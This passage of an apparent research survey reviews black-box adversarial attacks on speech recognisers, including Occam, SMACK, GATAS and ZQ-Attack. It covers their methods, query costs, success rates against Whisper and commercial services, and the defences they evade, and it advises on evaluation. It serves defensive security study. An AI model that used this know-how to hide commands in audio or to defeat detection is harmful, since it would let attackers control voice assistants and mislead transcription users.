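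Music hides an attack well, and the attacker doesn't have to suppress a spoken sentence in it. Zheng and colleagues also attacked speech, but only on the open-source DeepSpeech. After 200,000 queries, Occam reached 11.3 dB on LibriSpeech recordings and 13.8 dB on Common Voice, compared with about 1 dB or less for CMA-ES alone. The genetic attack of Taori and colleagues, which also needs the model's scores, forced the target on only one clip in ten from each collection, but its successes were quieter, at 14.7 and 17.7 dB.

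Occam's perturbations are fragile. When the researchers replaced each sample with the average of itself and its two neighbours, only two of ten attacks on Alibaba's service still worked. Reducing the audio to 12,000 samples per second and then restoring the original rate stopped all ten. The perturbations are probably fragile because the search ends right beside the point where the target text is lost. An attacker who knew about such a filter could include it in the search, as the researchers point out for the reduced sampling rate.

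All these results are for services as they were in 2021, and the companies did not publish the services' designs. The results can't show whether Occam would work on wav2vec 2.0, Whisper or the same companies' services today. Commercial systems can change quickly. Zheng and colleagues note that *Devil's Whisper*, an attack published in 2020, no longer worked on updated versions of Apple's Siri.

Attacks can also use transcripts efficiently by learning from earlier queries. Biolková and Nguyen trained a network to predict where the boundary lies between a correct and a changed transcript, and used its predictions to guide the search. Like Occam, their attack changes the waveform directly.

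### Changing sounds that louder sounds hide

Signal-processing attacks also improved. *Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2022) used frequency masking, in which loud sounds hide fainter ones. The program cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, finds the strongest peaks in each, and uses them to calculate the level below which a listener should not hear other sounds.

The program then changes only the hidden sounds. One version deletes them, and another raises them to just below the level where people could hear them. The deleting version resembles Kenansville, which also removes weak components, but it sets its threshold using a model of hearing, while Kenansville uses a single strength for the whole clip.

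The program needs no queries if it changes every frame. It can instead change only the "important" frames, which it finds by silencing one frame at a time and checking whether the transcript changes. This keeps the audio closer to the original but takes one query per frame.

The table shows results on 200 Common Voice clips. Sound quality is a PESQ score, an automatic comparison with the original on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5.

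| Attack | WER, DeepSpeech (%) | WER, Sphinx (%) | WER, Google (%) | Sound quality | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenansville | 39 | 44 | 14 | 3.12 | 18 |
| Delete hidden sounds, all frames | 44 | 50 | 38 | 3.13 | 2.5 |
| Raise hidden sounds, all frames | 44 | 47 | 40 | 3.22 | 3.5 |
| Delete hidden sounds, important frames | 39 | 40 | 36 | 4.29 | 154 |

Both versions of the masking attack had a small advantage over Kenansville on DeepSpeech and Sphinx, but on Google's service they caused nearly three times as many errors at about the same sound quality. A weak Kenansville result therefore doesn't rule out stronger signal-processing attacks.

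The comparison leaves out the WER on unaltered clips, so it is unclear how much the attack raised the WER. Common Voice recordings come from volunteers with ordinary microphones, and older recognisers may make many errors on them without any attack. Wu and Rajan also report success rates of 80% to 90% for attacks on all frames, but they count any transcript with at least one error as a success, even if the recogniser might have made that error anyway.

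Wu and Rajan write that people hear no difference, but they tested this only with PESQ scores. A score above 3 counts as good, and the attacks on all frames barely reached 3. Inaudible sounds would probably have scored higher. The study tested DeepSpeech and Sphinx, which were already old designs when it appeared, and included no self-supervised model.

### Fewer numbers to search

An attacker can search over the short list of numbers that controls a speech synthesiser, rather than the 80,000 samples of a five-second clip. Most random changes to the samples produce noise, so much of the search covers audio that no longer sounds like speech. Almost any setting of the synthesiser produces something that sounds like a voice.

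*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) searches over prosody, which includes pitch, rhythm, loudness and syllable length. A generative model takes the original recording, its text and a list of numbers describing the prosody, and produces the same sentence in the same voice with different intonation and timing.

SMACK searches in two stages. A genetic algorithm first looks for promising prosody, which is described by a list of numbers. It can add or delete numbers as well as change them, because longer speech needs a longer list. The second stage refines the best result with a gradient estimated from queries to the target model. The attacker sees only transcripts, so SMACK never uses that model's derivatives.

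Transcripts give coarse feedback. Yu and colleagues made it finer by scoring how words sound as well as how they are spelled. "Book" is two letter edits away from both "back" and "ok", but it sounds much closer to "back". Their score favours transcripts that sound like the target, and they use a neural network that rates speech quality to discourage unnatural results.

SMACK, a targeted attack, succeeded 84.9% of the time on average against DeepSpeech2, Sphinx and services from Google, Microsoft and iFlytek. In a study with 168 participants, most found its audio more natural than that of two attacks that add noise. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) describes a re-run against DeepSpeech2 on 500 Common Voice recordings, with a success rate of 87.6%, close to the 88.3% originally reported. That paper's detector, which also uses copies of the recogniser saved during training, caught 95.7% of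 the successful clips at a setting intended to reject 1% of genuine ones.

Changing only prosody limits which commands an attacker can produce, because stretching a vowel or moving an accent can't turn a sentence into an arbitrary other one. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) found that SMACK clips made for Google's service also fooled other commercial systems, but that the hidden command had to sound much like the speech carrying it. An 85% success rate on such targets is therefore not comparable with Carlini and Wagner's 100% on freely chosen sentences.

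*ALIF* also works inside a text-to-speech model, as Wilbrand Peña and colleagues explain. It distorts a phrase until only the recogniser understands it, which suits an attacker who wants to hide a command but not one who wants a conversation partner to understand words that the recogniser gets wrong.

### One weight per phoneme

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues designed GATAS (July 2026) to keep speech natural while changing its transcript. They present it as a way to test recognisers, but anyone who can submit audio and read the transcript could use it as an attack.

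GATAS works inside StyleTTS2, a text-to-speech model that describes each phoneme of a sentence with 512 numbers. For each phoneme i, the program takes the normal description $h_i$ and a random one $n_i$ with similar statistics, and mixes them:

$$h'_i = (1 - \kappa_i)\, h_i + \kappa_i\, n_i$$

The weight $\kappa_i$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the phoneme sounds normal, and at 1 its description is entirely random. The synthesiser turns the mixed descriptions into audio without changing the speaker's voice or timing. The search changes only the weights, so a sentence with 30 phonemes has 30 variables, compared with 48,000 if the search changed every audio sample in a three-second recording.

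An evolutionary algorithm searches for the best weights, with at most 10,000 queries per sentence. It scores each set of weights on how many of the sentence's meaningful words remain in the transcript and on how similar the audio is to the original, measured by PESQ. As in the attack by Khare and colleagues, it keeps the sets that no other set beats on both scores. It stops early if at least half of the meaningful words are missing and the PESQ score is about 3.5 or higher.

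Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested GATAS on Whisper tiny with the same 100 sentences as their waveform baseline, which mixes in noise using the same algorithm as GATAS. They also ran an untargeted version of SMACK and white-box PGD. The table includes listeners' ratings, from 1 to 5, of ten clips from each method.

| Method | Transcripts changed (%) | Characters changed (%) | Technical quality | Coherence | Average queries |
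|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | – | – | 4.92 | 4.01 | – |
| GATAS | 98 | 4.7 | 4.81 | 3.86 | 5,067 |
| Same algorithm on the waveform | 99 | 69.5 | 1.24 | 1.33 | 7,039 |
| SMACK, untargeted | 100 | 19.1 | 1.31 | 1.57 | 300 |
| PGD, with gradients | 100 | 15.7 | 3.73 | 3.98 | 200 |

GATAS changed nearly every transcript, and its audio sounded almost as clean as the unaltered speech. PGD needed far fewer queries and took 16 seconds per sentence, compared with 222 for GATAS.

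### Small errors, and perhaps different words

The 98% success rate counts any change to the transcript, including in runs that reached the query limit without removing half of the meaningful words. On average, GATAS changed 4.7% of the characters, which is just under two of the 37 characters (including spaces) in "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs". Changing two characters in the same word of that sentence would give a WER of 12.5%, within the range of increases the genetic attack caused in 2022. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues do not report WER, so GATAS may have done no more damage than the older attack, although its audio was much cleaner.

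The published examples change the transcript more than the average attack does. Whisper tiny transcribed the sentence about sugar as "A town of Shubber costs more than eggs", which changes about four times as many characters as average. In another example, "a grand season for hikes" became "a grand Caesar for Heiks".

A more basic doubt is whether the altered audio still says the original words. GATAS changes the descriptions of phonemes, and a changed phoneme can make a different word. If the synthesiser pronounces "town" instead of "pound", then "town" is the correct transcription. The researchers asked listeners about noise, clarity and coherence, but not about which words they heard. Listeners would still rate such a clip highly, because "a town of sugar" can be recorded just as cleanly as "a pound of sugar" and sounds only a little stranger.

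PESQ offers some protection because it compares the altered clip with the original. But it gives one score for the whole clip, so a single changed consonant, which lasts a fraction of a second, may barely affect it. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues say the audio in the "hikes" example has not changed significantly for a human listener, but they support this with a plot of frequencies instead of a transcription test. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a study of feature attacks through a surrogate, volunteers wrote down what they heard and got nearly every word right. Until someone runs the same test on GATAS, nobody can say how many of its successes are recognition errors.

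Whisper tiny is also the smallest model in its family. The words in the test sentences were hard to predict from context, so the recogniser had to rely mainly on the sound. In ordinary conversation, a larger model might infer a slightly mispronounced word from the words around it. The experiments used one synthetic voice, and GATAS creates its audio from text, so the results don't show that GATAS could alter an existing recording of a real speaker.

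### Search space against optimiser

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues argue that the choice of search space matters more than the algorithm or access to gradients. Their waveform control supports the claim about the algorithm, because it used the same algorithm and scores as GATAS but produced far worse audio. Searching over phonemes made it easier to change a transcript without adding noise.

However, the control is a weak waveform attack because it could only mix the speech with Gaussian noise, whereas PGD can adjust every sample individually. Listeners found PGD's speech about as coherent as the unaltered version, so effective and fairly unobtrusive changes to the waveform exist, but the evolutionary search did not find them. The researchers do not state how many weights the waveform search adjusted, so it could have failed because it had more variables, because it used plain noise, or both.

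A speech-based search space is not enough by itself either. SMACK also searched over features of speech, but in this test its audio was almost as bad as the waveform search's. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues had replaced SMACK's targeted objective but kept its original settings, and they attribute the poor result partly to that change. Listeners in the original SMACK study rated its audio much better.

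The optimiser matters too, at least for targeted attacks. Occam and CMA-ES alone both searched the waveform with the same information and number of queries, but Occam's perturbations were less than half as large. This advantage nearly disappeared when any wrong transcript counted as success. Better optimisers may therefore help most when the attacker needs a specific phrase, while a better search space helps keep the audio natural.

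The claim that representation matters more than gradients is harder to support. GATAS produced cleaner audio than PGD, but PGD changed more than three times as many characters. A fair comparison would adjust both attacks to cause the same number of errors, then compare audio quality. It would also include a gradient attack on the phoneme weights, to show how much gradients add once the attacker has a good search space. The surrogate attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* suggests that gradients could add a lot. It followed gradients through speech features and caused many errors even in recognisers it had never queried.

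## What a threat model without gradient access may assume

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, what the attacker can see and how much effort the attacker can spend. An operator who keeps a recogniser's weights secret might look at the weak gradient-free results and reason like this:

1. Attackers do not have our gradients.
2. Attacks without gradients do little damage.
3. So our recogniser is safe.

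The argument's first two claims are often true, but whether the first holds depends on where the recogniser came from, and the evidence for the second covers only attacks that people have already tried.

### Secret weights with public parents

If a product is a fine-tuned version of a public model, an attacker can get useful gradients from the public model even when the product's weights are secret. Nafez and colleagues raised the average WER of privately fine-tuned recognisers from 16% to 93% using only the public versions. Olivier and Raj had warned in 2022 that building private recognisers on public speech encoders was dangerous.

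Sometimes the weights are public. When Fang and colleagues attacked OpenAI's transcription service in 2024, it ran Whisper large-v2, which anyone can download. They treated the service as a black box for the experiment, but a real attacker would have had no reason to. Outsiders often can't tell which model a company started from, but the operator knows, so whether the weights are public is the easiest part of the argument for the operator to check.

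### Which gradient-free attacks are weak

Without gradients, the genetic attack and Kenansville generally do little damage at 20 dB or quieter. An attacker without gradients does more damage by using a better search, accepting a louder perturbation or changing the speech itself.

Occam, the transcript-only attack of 2021, still worked on newer systems. Fang and colleagues reran it in 2024 with 30,000 queries per clip, and it made services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI transcribe all ten chosen commands. The original audio clips were songs, and the average SNR was 12.5 dB. Occam's design guarantees success, so only the loudness of the added noise was in doubt. Still, the large and varied training set of OpenAI's Whisper did not prevent the attack.

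Other attackers need far fewer queries. *PhantomSound* (2023) estimates gradients from changes in the transcript, and reports about 300 queries to produce wrong text on commercial services and about 1,500 to produce chosen text. *ALIF*, which produces unintelligible speech, averaged about 35 queries. That figure seems to be for one candidate clip, and the researchers kept the best of ten candidates per phrase, so each phrase would have needed about 350. Averaged over several settings, 9.7 to 11.9 of 12 phrases worked, depending on the service. With a single query per candidate, 2.7 to 5 worked.

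### Failed attacks do not set a limit

Suppose S(a) is the damage that attack a does for a fixed goal and a fixed limit on loudness. Let T be the attacks that the operator has tested without using the weights, B all possible attacks without the weights, and W all possible attacks with them. Then

$$\max_{a \in T} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in B} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in W} S(a)$$

The second inequality holds because an attacker with the weights can run a private copy and ignore the gradients. The operator wants to know the middle term, but testing the genetic attack gives only the left one, however many clips are used. If the attack fails on all 100 clips, its true success rate on similar clips is probably below 3%, by the rule of dividing three by the number of trials, but a different attack could still succeed every time.

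The failure of one attack doesn't prove that a recogniser is secure. The older attack Devil's Whisper had stopped working on Apple's Siri by 2021, but that year Zheng and colleagues got Siri to accept six of ten commands with a new attack, NI-Occam, without querying it while preparing the audio. NI-Occam uses the gradients of the open-source Kaldi to embed a spoken command in a song. Three years later, Fang and colleagues got Siri to accept ten of ten commands with ZQ-Attack.

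### Evidence at each level of access

The best published attack for an attacker who can see the model's scores may be selective gradient estimation, a refinement of the attack by Taori and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues give its success rate on DeepSpeech as 98%. They say it needs about 300,000 queries, while Fang and colleagues say about 100,000. Olivier and Raj left stronger black-box attacks to future work, and nobody appears to have published a test of selective gradient estimation on wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper.

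| Attacker's access | Strongest evidence | Queries to the target | Little or no testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chosen sentence on every clip for five of seven recognisers, at 32–40 dB (Olivier and Raj) | None on the live service | Quiet perturbations played in many real rooms |
| Scores | 98% success with chosen text on DeepSpeech, reported by Zheng and colleagues | 100,000–300,000 | Gradient estimation on wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper |
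| Transcripts, with queries | All ten commands on every service tried, at 12–14 dB (Zheng and colleagues; Fang and colleagues) | 10,000–30,000 | WER on ordinary speech with a large current model |
| No queries, but a public relative | WER from 16% to 93% at 27 dB or quieter (Nafez and colleagues) | 0 | Chosen text, and playback through the air |
| No queries and no known relative | All ten commands on three commercial services, at about 22 dB (Fang and colleagues); WER of about 40% on two CTC models (*Beyond Waveform Robustness*) | 0 | Long chosen sentences hidden in speech |

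The bottom row is the most awkward for an operator who relies on secrecy. Outsiders can say only that the commercial services also have "no known relative", because the owners do not publish their designs.

### Wrong text, chosen text and commands through the air

Any attack that forces a chosen text also produces wrong text, so producing wrong text should be easier. The published results don't show this clearly, because studies of the two goals start from different audio. Attacks that hide a command usually put it in a song, and the recogniser has to ignore the singer. An attacker who wants to garble the transcript of a phone call has to spoil many clearly spoken words while the other person on the call still understands them. A recogniser could transcribe commands hidden in music and still transcribe attacked speech quite well.

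Playing a command through the air adds echo and noise, but the attacker can retry. Fang and colleagues made ten clips for each command, played each up to three times and counted the command as a success if any clip worked. On average, 6.6 of the ten clips worked. Zheng and colleagues also allowed three plays, and NI-Occam succeeded on 52% of commands across five devices. If the plays were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 22% per play. Counting the best of several tries is fair when one success is enough, as for a burglar opening a door, but it would be misleading for a caller who needs every sentence to be misrecognised. The test conditions were also easy, with the loudspeaker 10 to 15 cm from the device in a quiet room.

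An attack that fools a company's speech API may not fool its products. Only 5 of the 10 *ALIF* clips that fooled Microsoft's API also fooled its subtitling service, and for iFlytek the count was 5 of 11.

### What a query costs

According to *ALIF*, 300,000 queries to Google's service cost about 1,200 US dollars, or 0.4 cents each. The table applies that price to several attacks and adds a hypothetical limit of 1,000 queries a day.

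| Attack | Queries per clip | Cost (US dollars) | Days at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack of Taori and colleagues | 300,000 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Occam, chosen text | 30,000 | 120 | 30 |
| *PhantomSound*, chosen text | 1,500 | 6 | 1.5 |
| *ALIF*, through the air | 400 | 1.60 | Under 1 |
| *PhantomSound*, wrong text | 300 | 1.20 | Under 1 |
| Kenansville | 15 | 0.06 | Under 1 |
| ZQ-Attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

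A daily query limit would make the genetic attack infeasible and Occam slow, but it would barely affect the other attacks. The genetic attack was already the weakest on newer recognisers.

Hiding the scores has a similar effect. It rules out any search that needs a loss, including the genetic attack in the form that Olivier and Raj used. Devil's Whisper uses confidence scores to select audio for training its surrogate, and Zheng and colleagues had to omit that step on three services that return only text. The attack succeeded for 3, 4 and 7 of ten commands on those services, compared with 5 and 8 on the two that return scores. The services differ in other ways and ten commands is a small sample, so the scores may not explain the gap. Occam doesn't use scores and succeeded on all five services.

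Logging could do more, because a search sends many nearly identical clips. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) trained a network to recognise similar queries and found that it easily detected the best attacks of the time. The paper reports that the defence also held against "query blinding", in which the attacker disguises the queries so they no longer resemble each other. Later systems compare each new query with the most similar one in a stored history. One of them, Blacklight, also withstands an attacker who spreads the queries over many accounts, according to *AdvQDet* (2024).

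Research on detecting attacks by their similar queries developed around image classifiers, and nobody appears to have published a test on a speech recogniser. Fang and colleagues write that a speech service could easily detect large numbers of similar queries, but they did not test this. A detector would have to distinguish attacks from honest repetition, since a household may ask for the same light every evening and an app may resend a clip after a lost connection. It would also have little to detect in Kenansville's 15 queries, and nothing in audio that an attacker prepared on a surrogate model.

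Updates to the recogniser also make attacks harder. *ALIF* notes that fine-tuning on new data can make old attack clips useless, so an attacker who needed 30,000 queries must then start again. Updates protect less against attacks made through a public parent model, because those attacks can survive a good deal of fine-tuning.

### What an evaluation should report

An operator should run gradient attacks even if no attacker will ever have the weights, because these attacks show whether harmful perturbations exist close to ordinary audio. If a gradient attack succeeds at 35 dB and the genetic attack fails at 20 dB, the recogniser's only protection is that the perturbations are hard to find, and a better search or a good surrogate could remove that protection. A failed gradient attack is more reassuring, provided the evaluator has ruled out gradient masking.

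If the recogniser is derived from a public model, the evaluator should create perturbations using that model and test them on the finished recogniser. This takes little effort and doesn't require guessing how skilled the attacker is, because anyone can obtain the public model.

At least one attack should change features of speech instead of adding noise to the waveform. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested Whisper small behind AudioPure, a defence that uses a generative model to clean the audio. The WER was 6.2% on unattacked speech and 8.4% under PGD. Those results alone would suggest that the defence worked almost perfectly, but the WER rose to 70.9% under the feature attack. That attack uses gradients from a surrogate model, so an evaluator who wants to cover attackers who can query the recogniser should add a gradient-free search such as GATAS.

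Each result needs the SNR, the number of queries, the rule for counting a success, and the WER on unaltered audio, so that readers can calculate how much the attack raised the WER. It also needs a listening test. For an untargeted attack, listeners should write down the words they hear. For a hidden command, the test should check whether they notice it.

Playback equipment can affect how many hidden commands people recognise. Fang and colleagues played clips to 38 people, repeating a clip if the listener heard speech in the background. Through laptop speakers, the listeners recognised 3.7% of the commands hidden by ZQ-Attack, compared with 22.6% through noise-cancelling headphones. For commands hidden by Occam, the figures were 36% and 55%.

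An operator could then claim, for example, that "with 10,000 transcript-only queries at 20 dB, none of these four attacks raised WER by more than five points". This is narrower than "secure against black-box attacks", but a test can support it.

### Callers who want to be misheard

Recognisers that resist signal-processing attacks benefit their operators but disadvantage the dissidents Kenansville was meant to help, whose governments may search transcribed calls for keywords. Abdullah and colleagues found that the attack worked in near real time and remained effective over a mobile network.

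On newer recognisers, it probably leaves too many words intact. At 15 dB, the English transformer that Pizarro and colleagues tested had a WER of about 14%. If a keyword is lost at that rate and the speaker uses it three times, the chance that at least one instance survives is

$$1 - 0.14^3 \approx 99.7\%$$

A keyword search needs only one hit, and at 10 dB, where the WER was 41%, its chance of getting one is still 93%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the keyword is no harder to recognise than the average word. The recogniser might miss an unusual name more often.

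Stronger attacks are poor substitutes. The surrogate attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* might work for a recorded message but is too slow for a conversation. Chiquier and colleagues' camouflage runs in real time, but wav2vec 2.0 transcribed most words correctly despite it.

A caller should also plan for the attack to fail, whereas an operator should plan for the best attack that anyone might find. Callers never see the transcript, so they get no warning when the attack fails. Whoever stored the call can also transcribe it again years later with a better recogniser.
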